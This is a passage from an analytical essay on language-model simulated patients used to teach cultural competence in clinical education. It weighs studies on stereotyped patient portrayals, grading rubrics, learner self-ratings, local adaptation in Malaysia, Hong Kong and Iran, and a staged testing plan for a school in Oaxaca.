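If students who practised on Boston patients did worse in such a trial, they might have learned less, or they might have learned something false. A student could look for the wrong signs of a problem, adopt manners that don't suit her patients, become overconfident, or come to believe a stereotype. Researchers have observed the beginnings of all four, but only during practice or soon after it. None of the simulator studies below followed learners into work with real patients, so any harm to patients is an inference.

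The risk is greatest in tools meant to teach students to work with patients from other backgrounds. A patient's culture is a minor detail in most simulators, but in these tools it is the subject of the lesson. The students who most need that lesson are also the least likely to notice mistakes in it.

### Looking for the wrong signs

A trainee psychiatrist might practise on simulated Afro-Caribbean patients who nearly all use cannabis. When a real Afro-Caribbean man later tells her that he feels watched, she might spend most of the interview asking about drugs and never learn that he has barely slept since his brother died.

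This encounter is invented, but language models do write such patients. *Almost Clinical* (2026) examines fictional mental-health records generated by two models, Llama and Mistral, though no trainee practised on them. Marijuana came up 25 times in Llama's stories of White British patients and 1,189 times in its stories of Afro-Caribbean patients. The Afro-Caribbean stories came in two versions, so the fair ratio is probably nearer 24 to 1 than 48 to 1. Mistral's counts were 26 and 77, or about 1.5 to 1 on the same basis, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

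Careful case writers can't rule out misleading signs either, because the model generates unscripted replies. *Telehealth Simulations with Generative Artificial Intelligence in Midwifery Education* (McGrew, Faucett and colleagues, 2025) describes online appointments that ten students at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee held with two simulated patients. Amber Luckett is 17, has a six-month-old baby and lives in a mobile home in rural Appalachia. Ubah Dahir is a 25-year-old Somali American television reporter who wears a hijab in public and eats only halal food. She has just found out she is pregnant, which she wanted but had not planned.

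Students should notice that Ubah needs vitamins in capsules made without pork, which is useful to know and will apply to many other Muslim patients. But the model also added signs that nobody had planned. Amber told several students that her main support was her best friend's father, and they began to worry about abuse. When one student kept asking Ubah about her mixed feelings, Ubah said she might want an abortion.

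If a real patient made either statement, a midwife would have to take it seriously. In the simulation, though, the first was an accident, and in the second the model may just have followed the student's lead. The students' worry about Amber was observed, but it is only an inference that they might become more suspicious of rural families or learn to keep pressing patients until they admit something.

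### Feedback that rewards the wrong manners

*Co-Designing a Chatbot for Culturally Competent Clinical Communication* (Radovanović and Li, 2025) describes a tool that also grades the student. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the patient, then a second copy of GPT-4o gives nine marks from 1 to 5. The marks are based on the three parts of the ACT model of cultural competence, which are activating awareness, connecting relations and transforming care. Third-year students at a UK medical school tried the tool in two teaching sessions and completed 29 conversations.

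One patient, Omar Ali, is a 50-year-old mechanic with a North African background who has lower back pain and prefers natural remedies. To get full marks with him, a student must openly acknowledge her own cultural biases, discuss the historical events behind the issue and propose lasting changes to its social causes. The marking instructions refer to the student's "arguments" and "the debate topic", so they may originally have been written for debates.

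Many students complained that the feedback overemphasised history, especially after short, routine consultations. These complaints are the best direct evidence that a simulator can reward the wrong behaviour.

The scoring guide also includes a sample statement in which a speaker admits that growing up in a city may have limited her view of rural healthcare. That could be thoughtful in a seminar, but if a nursing student in Oaxaca said it to a farmer with back pain, he might wonder why she was talking about herself, and she would have less time to ask when the pain started.

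Nobody has checked whether the British students took such habits into a clinic. Their complaints suggest they could recognise poor advice about the kind of consultation they knew. Students learning to talk to people from an unfamiliar culture have less knowledge to judge such advice by.

Stronger evidence that marks can change a learner's manner comes from a study in which the learner was a language model. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had a small Google model practise interviews with simulated patients and adjusted it according to another model's marks. When psychiatrists then played the patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the same model without the training. Other psychiatrists rated the trained model higher in 46 of 60 pairs of interviews, so its new habits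 were mostly good. Marks given for other things would presumably have produced other habits. People learn differently, but they also tend to do what earns marks.

### More confidence, but more skill?

A student persuades Omar Ali to try a painkiller, and he thanks her. She gets a good mark and concludes that she works well with patients who distrust medicine. A real patient with the same doubts might also thank her but never take the pills.

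The first half of this story is realistic, because students found the simulated patients too compliant. Software that labels emotions in text also rated the patients as less nervous as the conversations went on. Radovanović and Li think the most likely reason was how the students handled the conversation. But an agreeable model might produce a calmer patient no matter what the student wrote, which could be tested by having someone write deliberately tactless messages.

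The students' marks did not differ significantly between the four patients. Radovanović and Li take this as a sign that the students coped about equally well with all of them, but with only about seven conversations per patient, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other studies rely on learners' opinions of the tool or of themselves. In *The Digital Standardized Patient*, Rao, Lee and colleagues had 16 surgical residents (qualified doctors training as surgeons) use simulated patients for two weeks. The two scenarios came from PACTS, a US curriculum on caring for patients from different backgrounds. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *The PACTS Trial*, that curriculum grew out of research with surgeons, patients and experts.

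On average, the residents rated the simulation 4.27 for clinical accuracy, 4.00 for realism and 3.87 for supporting culturally sensitive communication, presumably out of 5. They found it more useful for discussing pain (4.40) than for dealing with mistrust of medicine (3.40), which probably depends more on a patient's history and community. The ratings are an encouraging sign that residents would use the tool, but they don't show that anyone became better at caring for patients. A resident with a mistaken picture of a group could easily find a mistaken character realistic.

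*A Randomized Crossover Trial*, an evaluation of PACTS, shows that self-ratings can rise more than knowledge. Among residents who took the course first, self-assessed skills rose from 74.5 to 85.0 per cent, while knowledge scores rose from 71.3 to 74.3 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. The residents may have been right that their skills improved, since a knowledge test can miss an improvement in how someone talks to patients, but their self-ratings alone can't show that they were.

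Fung et al. (2025) had 44 nursing students from Hong Kong, Taiwan, Thailand, Spain, South Korea and Australia use both an AI patient and a 360-degree video, in random order. The students reported more cultural awareness afterwards, with no significant difference between the two methods. Every student received training, and the sessions included discussions of cultural differences in care, so those discussions could explain the whole change.

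It is well established that learners feel more capable after this kind of training, but whether they overestimate their ability is still unknown.

### When a stereotype becomes familiar

A physiotherapist at an Australian hospital, who had moved from China three years earlier, practised interviewing patients by voice with GPT-4o. She had it play a 45-year-old woman with neck pain three times, first as a Chinese patient, then as an Australian and then as an Indian.

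The Chinese patient lived with her parents, who helped look after her. The Australian had a supportive partner and spent weekends gardening and having barbecues with friends. The Indian was a housewife who cooked, cleaned and took care of her family despite the pain.

The physiotherapist quickly moved on from the Chinese parents, and later explained that she had recognised a stereotype. She responded warmly to the Australian's account of her life, although she later called that a stereotype too. When the Indian patient said she wanted to recover soon, the physiotherapist herself added that this was because of all the housework. She had only ever treated one Indian patient, a man, and she later told the researchers that she didn't know whether the Indian housewife was a stereotype.

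The researchers think the physiotherapist picked up a stereotype through the conversation. They may be right, but the patient had already mentioned the housework several times, and a good physiotherapist accepts what a patient tells her about her own life. The Indian patient also came last, so the physiotherapist may have become more talkative with practice. To show that she had learned something about Indian women in general, the researchers would have needed to give her another Indian patient and see whether she assumed that this one was a housewife too.

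More practice might even make people more critical. Another user spent two weeks with a chatbot that played a "language and culture buddy", and by the end she was testing it, teasing it and picking out its clichés. She had time to get bored with the character, unlike a student doing a 20-minute exercise.

### An insider and an outsider

The physiotherapist noticed different things in different patients, depending on how well she knew each patient's culture. In a second comparison, two international medical trainees each interviewed a simulated 65-year-old Nigerian woman with a sore throat. One trainee was an insider to the patient's culture and the other was an outsider, and the researchers used the same prompt for both interviews.

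During the interview, the outsider resisted the Nigerian English in the patient's speech, but afterwards she called the simulation "genuine" and "natural". The insider went along with the patient's cultural stories, but afterwards criticised her as a "Hollywood" caricature (in the everyday sense, not the measured effect described earlier). The researchers also found that particular keywords triggered separate, stereotyped profiles instead of one continuous identity.

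A developer who asked only the outsider would have concluded that the patient was realistic, and one who read only the insider's transcript might have too, because the criticism came later. This is a good reason to doubt realism ratings from learners who don't know the culture. If most of the 16 surgical residents were outsiders to the patients they met, their average realism rating of 4.00 is weak evidence that the patients were realistic.

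In conversation, the physiotherapist avoided the stereotype of a Chinese family, while the insider with the Nigerian patient played along. Two people are too few to show which response is more common. Both insiders recognised clichés about their own culture when someone asked them afterwards, and asking is easy for a developer to do.

### How a simulated patient speaks

Speech is one of the first things a learner notices, and Lee, Chang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, studied it in more detail. They had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 play patients who speak African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, a speaker may say "He tall" instead of "He is tall". The models answered six routine questions in each of six cases from the US medical licensing exam. Two researchers then marked dialect features and other informal expressions.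 The table shows the average number per answer:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical case only | 0 | 0 |
| Case and an instruction to speak as many African Americans do | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Case and a list of 37 dialect features | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Case, instruction and list | 9.8 | 16.1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that simply mentioning African Americans can make the models produce stereotyped speech. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they explicitly asked for the dialect in the second prompt and had removed the patients' ethnicity from the cases. A better test would be to put "African American" back in the profile, give no instruction about speech, and see whether the patient talks differently.

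The study also treats the prompt that produced the most features as the most effective, but an answer with 16 features is more realistic than one with 8 only if real patients talk that way. The study had no recordings of real patients for comparison, and many people speak more formally to a doctor than to their family. Llama used the word "doc" 112 times in 108 answers, which seems like a lot for any group of patients. A student who practised with it might expect Black patients to talk like this, but the study didn't include any students.

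Simulated patients that got migrants' speech right could still be very useful to doctors in South Korea. Lee and colleagues describe research on Korean-speaking migrants from China who visit clinics there. Local doctors often don't recognise the migrants' words for symptoms and may order unnecessary tests.

### Who wrote and checked the patients?

| Tool | Who wrote the cultural content | Who checked it | What the study measured |
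|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients (Rao and colleagues) | The PACTS team, after research with surgeons, patients and experts | Residents rated the realism | Residents' opinions |
| UK chatbot (Radovanović and Li) | A medical educator, an AI specialist and medical students | The same three groups | A model's marks and students' opinions |
| Midwifery patients (McGrew and colleagues) | Teachers who had treated similar patients | Other teachers, none of whom shared Ubah's background | Students' and teachers' opinions |
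| African American speech (Lee and colleagues) | Researchers, using studies of the dialect | An African American nurse checked the list of features | Features per answer, with no learners |

The PACTS scenarios seem to have the best foundation, since patients contributed to the research behind them. But good research on a scenario doesn't control what the model adds, as Amber's best friend's father shows. The nurse's approval is also limited, because she checked the features the models were supposed to use, and an answer made up entirely of authentic features can still sound unlike any real person.

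The UK scenarios show what someone familiar with teaching can miss. One patient, Eliza Li, is obese, with a body mass index of 31.5. In the easy version she says being plump is a sign of health in her culture, in the medium one she dismisses the risks as "a Western idea", and in the hard one she rejects the advice as culturally disconnected. Her profile never names the culture, so the model has little besides her surname to infer it from.

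Omar Ali also becomes more resistant at each level. A student who works through all the versions could easily learn that culture makes patients difficult. Ubah is a better example, because her religion affects which vitamins she can take but doesn't explain everything she does.

### Is an imperfect patient better than none?

The developers' strongest argument is that many students would otherwise get hardly any practice with patients unlike themselves. McGrew and colleagues point out that midwifery students in homogeneous areas meet few such patients, and that schools there struggle to recruit suitable actors. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* that actors can't represent the full diversity of patients. Their Swiss tool has fields for cultural background and language proficiency, but they tested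 its usability and realism, not what students learned from it. UNSW's *AI Insider* also notes limits on how many conversations volunteers can offer and how severe a situation they can be asked to act out.

Students also see an advantage in practising without an audience. A clumsy first question about a hijab does no harm when the patient is a computer program. Some users of the UK chatbot felt less anxious with it than with actors or classmates, and freer to explore sensitive subjects.

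Actors don't always get a culture right either. In *Experiences of simulated patients in providing feedback in communication skills teaching*, actors describe scripts with so little personal detail that they have to make up the patient's personality and social situation. Schools usually cast actors by characteristics such as age, race and weight, which can help the actors draw on their own lives but depends on who is available. *Simulation for Teaching on Racial Microaggressions and Bystander Intervention* notes that the local pool of actors may not be very diverse, and advises against always casting the same group as the aggressors. *Developing Disability-Focused Pre-Health and Health Professions Curricula* warns that using non-disabled actors invites stereotyped portrayals of disabled people.

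A stereotype can even be useful if the lesson is about the clinician. In *Addressing microaggressions in racially charged patient-provider interactions*, a Black actor plays a low-income mother of five who wants help to have another child. The researchers wanted to see how clinicians responded to a situation that might provoke prejudice. The same character would be harmful in a lesson on what Black mothers are like.

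A language model shouldn't have to meet a standard that actors don't meet. But an actor's mistake reaches only the students in one room, while a model's mistake could be taught at many schools because they use the same few models.

The argument from lack of alternatives also depends on imperfect practice being better than none, which these studies do not test. A trial like the one proposed for Oaxaca could test this by comparing students who used the simulator with students who had only ordinary teaching. But the real patients would have to include some from the character's community who are unlike her. For Ubah, these might be Somali American women who don't follow a halal diet.

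Such patients are essential because a stereotype helps with people who happen to fit it. Suppose the simulator makes students 30 percentage points more likely to give suitable advice to women who eat only halal food, but 20 points more likely to make a wrong assumption about women who don't. If 60 per cent of a clinic's Somali American patients eat only halal food and both outcomes matter equally, the net effect is

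0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = +10 points

If only 30 per cent do, it is

0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 20 = −5 points

The same simulator would then help in the first clinic and do harm in the second. A third group of students could discuss each practice session with someone from the community, which would show whether the discussion undoes the harm.

Patients could judge the result. Eastern Virginia Medical School's *The Provider Awareness and Cultural Dexterity Toolkit for Surgeons Trial* describes a plan to evaluate PACTS partly through reports from the residents' own patients. According to the American College of Surgeons, 30 per cent of patients at the eight hospitals in that trial said their care had not been culturally dexterous, and Black patients said so more often than white patients. Detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per cent would take roughly 290 patients in each group, and more in practice, because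 patients who see the same doctor tend to have similar experiences.

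## How can a training tool be adapted and tested for another culture?

If a school finds stereotypes or other faults in an imported simulator, the smallest change it can make is to translate the text. The next smallest is to edit profile fields such as nationality and insurance. Local clinicians can go further and rewrite the cases, including who comes with the patient and what the patient mentions first. Developers can also train the model on local dialogue, which changes its replies in situations the profile doesn't cover.

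Translating a training tool leaves its content unchanged. Bui and colleagues cite the makers of a Chinese medical test, who warn that questions translated from English may not fit local practice, partly because they overlook traditional Chinese medicine. Editing a character profile's fields may add little, as when the American divorcee was made Bangladeshi by changing the nationality and language.

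*Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes surface adaptation, which changes visible features such as language, from deep adaptation, which deals with social, cultural and historical influences on behaviour. Whether training a model counts as deep adaptation depends on the dialogue used. A model trained on translated American consultations would only get better at imitating how Americans talk in consultations.

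### Training a model on Malay consultations

Medical teaching in Malaysia is often in English, but patients tend to describe their symptoms in Malay or a mix of the two. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, Ismail, Azman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated patient for third-year Malaysian medical students.

The team used GPT-5 to write 63,250 exchanges rather than recording real patients. Each exchange has one question from a doctor and one reply from a patient, and the set covers nine branches of internal medicine. The prompts specified the diagnosis, the purpose of the question and the patient's background, mood and understanding of health. The team asked for English and Malay versions with everyday local expressions.

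If the doctor asked about something missing from the profile, the patient was supposed to reply with a question such as "Why do you ask?" This stops the model from inventing medical facts. But a student who sensibly asks about recent travel might conclude that patients resent the question.

Twenty-four consultants scored 59,184 of the exchanges from 1 to 5. The doctors' questions averaged 4.52 and the patients' replies 4.58. Averages for the nine branches ranged from 3.99 to 4.94, but each branch had its own raters, and some may have been stricter than others. One cardiologist scored all 2,843 heart exchanges and gave nearly every one a 4, so those scores do little to help a developer find the bad exchanges.

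The consultants' written comments were more useful. The simulated doctors asked about several symptoms at once, repeated themselves and forgot to ask about surgery, travel or work. The simulated patients explained too much, described pain using anatomical directions and used formal or medical words. Consultants suggested words that patients would use, such as "ubat kencing manis" for diabetes medicine and "seram sejuk" for chills. One simulated patient took a medicine called "uric acid", but there is no such medicine.

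The team's rule was to drop any exchange that scored 1 or 2, along with incomplete or duplicate ones. This removed only 298 exchanges, which doesn't fit the published scores. Scores between 3 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 1, but the respiratory medicine questions had one of 1.20. The figures for respiratory medicine, infectious disease and neurology together imply that at least 600 questions scored 1 or 2. Either the figures contain an error or the team kept several hundred low-scoring exchanges.

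The remaining exchanges belonged to 2,497 simulated patients. The team used the exchanges of 1,997 patients to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had already adapted to Malaysia, and those of another 250 to choose the best version during training. Training adjusted about half a per cent of the model's parameters and took 2 hours and 14 minutes on one graphics card.

The last 250 patients formed the test set. Each set-up read a consultation and wrote the patient's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the reply, guided by 120 examples with consultants' scores.

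| Set-up | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Malaysian Llama trained on the new dialogues | 4.772 |
| Malaysian Llama without this training | 4.684 |
| The same untrained model with 5 examples in the prompt | 3.992 |
| The same untrained model with 15 examples in the prompt | 3.980 |

Training raised the average score by 0.088 points, equivalent to 22 of the 250 replies each scoring one point higher. Ismail and colleagues give no margin of error and warn against treating the trained model as superior. Oddly, the score fell by much more with examples in the prompt, which they suggest may be due to the choice of examples or the length of the prompt.

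The consultants' 4.58 rating was for text written by GPT-5. No clinician rated the trained model's replies, which are what students would see. The comparison also left out GPT-5, so we don't know whether training a small model works better than prompting GPT-5.

The trained model also learned from GPT-5's portrayal of a Malaysian patient. The team selected exchanges by score, so a reply with an unnaturally formal word could stay in the data if it scored 3 or more. The team did not test whether the model could mix Malay and English as many patients do, and the data included no Mandarin or Tamil. The team also did not systematically record the patients' ethnicity or check for stereotypes, and no students took part.

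### A Cantonese-speaking patient in Hong Kong

Developers can sometimes build a local tool by rewriting the cases and the prompt, without training a model. In *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education* (2026), Chan, Hung and colleagues describe a game in which nursing students practise triage, deciding how urgently each patient needs care. GPT-4o plays the patients, writing in Traditional Chinese characters with Cantonese syntax. Standard written Chinese follows Mandarin grammar, so a patient who used it would sound stiff to students in Hong Kong.

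The research team and clinical educators wrote eight cases, and outside clinicians and nurses from Hong Kong's Hospital Authority checked that the cases fitted local triage. The team then tested six models on 50 questions. GPT-4o kept fully to the script in 90 per cent of its answers, compared with 46 per cent for DeepSeek-V2.5, so a model from a Chinese developer did not necessarily play a Cantonese-speaking patient well. However, the prompts and settings varied between models, so the results are not a fair ranking.

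After 226 students had tried Version 1, the team spent about seven months improving it. Version 2 had two or three sample dialogues per case, a memory of the conversation and stricter rules about staying in character. The team also reduced the randomness of the replies.

Microsoft's safety filter sometimes blocked ordinary Cantonese questions, including "Why do you come to see a doctor?", because it misclassified the phrasing as sensitive content. The team had to adjust the filter. Testing the tool only in English would not have revealed this fault.

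To compare the versions, the team put 25 questions about two cases, malaria and neutropenic fever (fever with a dangerously low count of certain white blood cells), to each version five times. The table shows how many of the 125 replies had each fault:

| Fault | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke as a nurse, doctor or assistant | 17 | 2 |
| Contradicted a symptom in the script | 16 | 4 |
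| Invented a symptom | 11 | 6 |
| Got the timing of symptoms wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Got travel or medical history wrong | 7 | 4 |
| Revealed hidden information, such as the diagnosis | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 11 | 0 |
| All faults | 78 (62.4%) | 21 (16.8%) |

This is a large improvement, but about one reply in six was still wrong. If faults occurred independently at that rate, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one about 84 per cent of the time. Ordinary conversations may go better, because some of the test questions were designed to make the patient drop its role or reveal secrets. That may also be why GPT-4o did so much better in the first test than in Version 1.

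The two raters were the lead developer and an investigator who had worked on the improvements, so they had reason to hope Version 2 would do better. They also checked replies against the script, which can't show whether people in Hong Kong talk that way. Most of the improvements would probably have helped an English-speaking patient just as much.

Students rated the game's usability on a scale from 0 to 100. Version 1 averaged 58.31 among 111 students in 2025, and Version 2 averaged 65.57 among 282 first-time users in 2026. But 49 per cent of the first group answered, compared with 95 per cent of the second. The 2025 students also tried Version 2 and gave it 62.65, a smaller rise that doesn't depend on comparing two groups. Chan and colleagues did not measure whether the students got better at triage.

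### Keeping the illness fixed and adapting the person

When a team rewrites a whole case for another country, it can accidentally change the illness. *PsyCPG*, a simulator of psychiatric patients in Persian, guards against this by storing clinical facts separately from personality and social background. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator, which a team mostly at the University of Tehran built to test AI interviewers. The design would also suit training.

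It starts with a de-identified psychiatric record and its diagnosis. Three separate requests to a language model then prepare the patient:

1. The first turns randomly drawn Big Five scores into a description of how the person behaves. The model doesn't see the record, so it can't turn a shy temperament into a symptom.
2. The second selects two to five items from a catalogue of 195, which a psychologist wrote for the study's setting. They cover subjects such as family involvement, privacy and reputation, and ways of expressing distress.
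3. The third looks for evidence of self-harm, violence or abuse in the record. The model may not add a risk that the record doesn't support.

A further request combines all this into a life story, and another checks the story against the record. The final profile lists each fact with its source and a rule for when the patient may reveal it. Depending on the rule, the patient may volunteer the fact, mention it when the subject comes up, give it only in answer to a direct question, or hold it back at first. The team started with 320 records and kept 212 profiles.

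One profile describes a 30-year-old woman who has feared serious illness, sometimes rabies, for about six months. She gets headaches and muscle twitches and avoids going out. A psychologist in Oaxaca could adapt the profile by changing whom she confides in and what she fears the neighbours might say, while keeping the muscle twitches and the six-month duration.

This separation keeps the correct diagnosis the same in every version, so a school can compare students' results across versions more fairly. Local experts can concentrate on what they know best without rechecking the whole medical history. If a simulated patient is flawed, the list of sources helps them see whether the fault came from the record or from something the model added.

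Mohammadi and colleagues point out that translating the catalogue would not be enough. A Spanish version would still describe family life and reputation as an expert in Iran sees them, so local experts would have to revise the items and then test the patients again.

The line between illness and culture isn't always clear, though. In the Changsha study, patients rarely volunteered hopelessness. A local expert could use the disclosure rules to keep hopelessness in the profile but have the simulated patient mention it only when asked. This partly solves the problem, but not if the record describes a form of illness that is unusual in the target setting.

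Two psychology experts tested the simulator on 30 cases. For each case, one expert interviewed the *PsyCPG* patient and the other interviewed a patient that the same model played directly from the record. Neither expert knew which kind of patient they were interviewing. The *PsyCPG* patients scored an average of 4.50 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.83 for the others. The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 3 interviews with *PsyCPG* patients and 11 with the others.

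The evidence is weakest for cultural and social authenticity, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain touches zero, so there may have been no gain. The trial also tested the whole system at once, so measuring the catalogue's contribution would require comparing the full system with a version that lacks the catalogue.

Still, having an expert write the cultural content seems safer than leaving it to the model. The psychiatric simulator by Schmidgall and colleagues generates beliefs about illness, stigma and religious considerations from a prompt that forbids stereotypes and requires variety within each culture. But the team did not match reviewers to the cultures they reviewed. A reviewer can easily miss an unfamiliar stereotype, as did the outsider who found the simulated Nigerian woman natural.

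*PsyInterviewee* (2026) also protects a patient's clinical facts from changes during the conversation. It did best on average in a comparison using 30 profiles, but two language models gave the ratings, no mental-health expert reviewed them, and all the conversations were in Chinese. Neither simulator has had the most important test for this purpose, in which experts in a second country replace the cultural content and local people judge the result.

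### Can a model do the adapting?

An expert's time is expensive, so it would help if a model could do some of this work. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (2026), Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson compared AI with a psychologist from Syria who lives in Sweden. Both translated two Swedish self-help texts into Arabic and adapted them, one about facing feared situations and the other about noticing automatic thoughts. Both got the same instructions, except that the AI was also told to play the role of a psychologist.

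The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each read two texts without knowing who had written them. The table shows the average ratings for cultural relevance, on a scale from 5 to 25:

| Text | AI, first rating | Psychologist, first rating | AI, second rating | Psychologist, second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing feared situations | 18.19 | 15.97 | 18.78 | 17.41 |
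| Noticing automatic thoughts | 18.81 | 16.81 | 17.59 | 18.44 |

The AI's advantage was statistically significant in the first rating (p = 0.02) but had disappeared by the second. Acceptability ratings did not differ significantly either time. Overall, the AI's texts seemed about as relevant as this psychologist's, though another psychologist might have done better or worse.

The raters were not patients, and about three-quarters had a university degree. Many were born in Scandinavia or Germany, so a text that suited them might not suit someone who had just arrived from Iraq. A model would probably do worse in Zapotec, an Indigenous language of Oaxaca, than in Arabic, which has plenty of training text.

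A simulated patient is harder to adapt than a fixed text because experts can't read everything it will say before trainees use it. A model could reasonably draft the cultural details of a case for local clinicians to correct. The clinicians would still need to talk to the simulated patient, since a good draft doesn't show how the model will behave in conversation.

### Is adaptation worth the cost?

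Researchers disagree about whether adaptation is worth the effort, and nearly all the evidence comes from treatments and health advice rather than training. Demetry and colleagues summarise evidence that adapted psychological treatments have slightly larger effects and that fewer people drop out of them.

*A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) combined 78 studies with 13,998 participants. Adapted treatments had a fairly large average advantage of 0.67 standard deviations over whatever each study compared them with, so this figure doesn't measure what adaptation alone adds. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pooled 16 trials and found a significant benefit for anxiety but not for depression or post-traumatic stress.

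Balci and colleagues, the best-known sceptics, write in their title that adaptation "might not be worth the effort". They reviewed 13 trials of adapted online programmes on subjects such as smoking and exercise. Overall, the programmes had no clear advantage over the active alternatives given to control groups, although three trials on physical activity showed a benefit. Nine of the 13 programmes had only surface changes, so the review provides little evidence about deep adaptation. Several control groups received something quite different from the adapted programme, such as a step counter or messages on other health topics, so those trials can't isolate the effect of adaptation.

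A fair test would compare the adapted version with the original, but few studies do this. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* describes a review of 55 studies, none of which made this comparison. According to *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, only a handful of studies have found adapted cognitive behavioural therapy more effective than the standard kind.

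The evidence that deep adaptation reduces drop-out is also mixed. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Tandon, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 trials. It reports drop-out below 11 per cent for deep adaptations made with local people, and up to 56 per cent for surface changes such as translation alone. But in the review's table, the programme with 56 per cent drop-out had also changed its content, length and examples. Another programme, which Native American clinicians and community reviewers helped to design, had 49 per cent drop-out.

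*Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* reports a randomised trial that compared surface with deep adaptation of a self-help app for Albanian speakers in Switzerland and Germany. Only 18 of 222 participants completed the final assessment, and five people in one group and six in the other finished the third session. Deep adaptation didn't solve the drop-out problem, and too few people remained to show whether it made the treatment work better.

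Cultural adaptation may help some treatments a little, but nobody can reliably say how much. Drop-out may matter less in training than in treatment, because a school can make an exercise compulsory. Accuracy may matter more, because students may apply a mistaken idea about one simulated patient to many real ones.

The time needed depends heavily on the method. Reading all 59,184 Malay exchanges at 20 seconds each would take about 330 hours, while the Syrian psychologist adapted two texts in four and a half hours. The consultants' most useful contribution was a list of recurring faults, and they could probably have found most of those faults in a few hundred exchanges. A school with little money should therefore start with a few cases and a small sample of conversations.

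### A practical order of tests

It makes sense to do the cheapest tests first, especially since a fault they reveal could otherwise spoil a more expensive test. For example, a trial with real patients is hard to interpret if the simulated patients were unrealistic or the scores were wrong.

| Test | What to compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The characters with local data | Facts that nobody records, and people who never reach a clinic |
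| Behaviour | The conversations with those of local people | Rare faults, and too little variety across the whole cast |
| Scoring | The model's marks with those of local experts | Habits that experts approve of but patients dislike |
| Learning | Trained and untrained students with real patients | Rare harms, and the reason for a poor result |

Suppose the nursing school in Oaxaca imports a simulator from Boston with 20 simulated patients, including Helen Marsh. Local nurses keep her tight chest and high blood pressure but change where she lives, her family and how she pays for care.

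**Profile.** The school compares the 20 patients with a year of records from a nearby clinic. It checks combinations of traits as well as totals, since the Korean profiles had the right number of women but made too many of them drivers. The records may show that few local women of 68 have had their blood pressure treated for nine years. They probably won't show how long the journey to the clinic took or who did the talking. Bui and colleagues cite Latin American workshops whose researchers argue that geography, money and infrastructure are closely tied to culture, so the school should also ask patients and community health workers about them.

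**Behaviour.** Next, nurses and patients from the area read 30 conversations with the simulated patients, mixed with transcripts of local people in similar consultations, without knowing which are which. They note unfamiliar words, symptoms that come out too early and relatives who are oddly silent. If a fault occurs in one conversation in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

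A fault that occurs in one conversation in 50 has only about a 45 per cent chance of appearing during testing. Someone should also read all 20 patient profiles together to check for repetition, because each could be believable alone even if every patient had the same cheerful daughter. Asking the tool a list of ordinary questions in local Spanish would show whether a safety filter blocks any of them.

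Two local nurse educators and the model then mark the same student conversations separately. Some of the conversations should include behaviour that a Boston marking scheme might penalise, such as greeting the whole family before asking about the pain. If the model disagrees with the educators, the educators' marks should count, because GPT-5.4 was a poor judge of the simulated clients of Sabour and colleagues. But if the educators often disagree with each other, the school needs a clearer marking scheme before it can judge the model.

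**Learning.** The trial with real patients proposed earlier is worth running only after these tests. If students who used the tool do no better than those with ordinary teaching, an unrealistic patient or a bad marking scheme is less likely to be the cause, because the earlier tests checked for both. The school could then check whether students had practised enough, or whether typing to a simulated patient is too different from sitting beside a real one.

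The school may have to repeat some of these checks when the supplier changes the model. The comparison with clinic records would still hold, because Helen Marsh's profile would be the same. But the new model might make her more talkative or mark students more harshly, so the school would have to test her behaviour and the scoring again.
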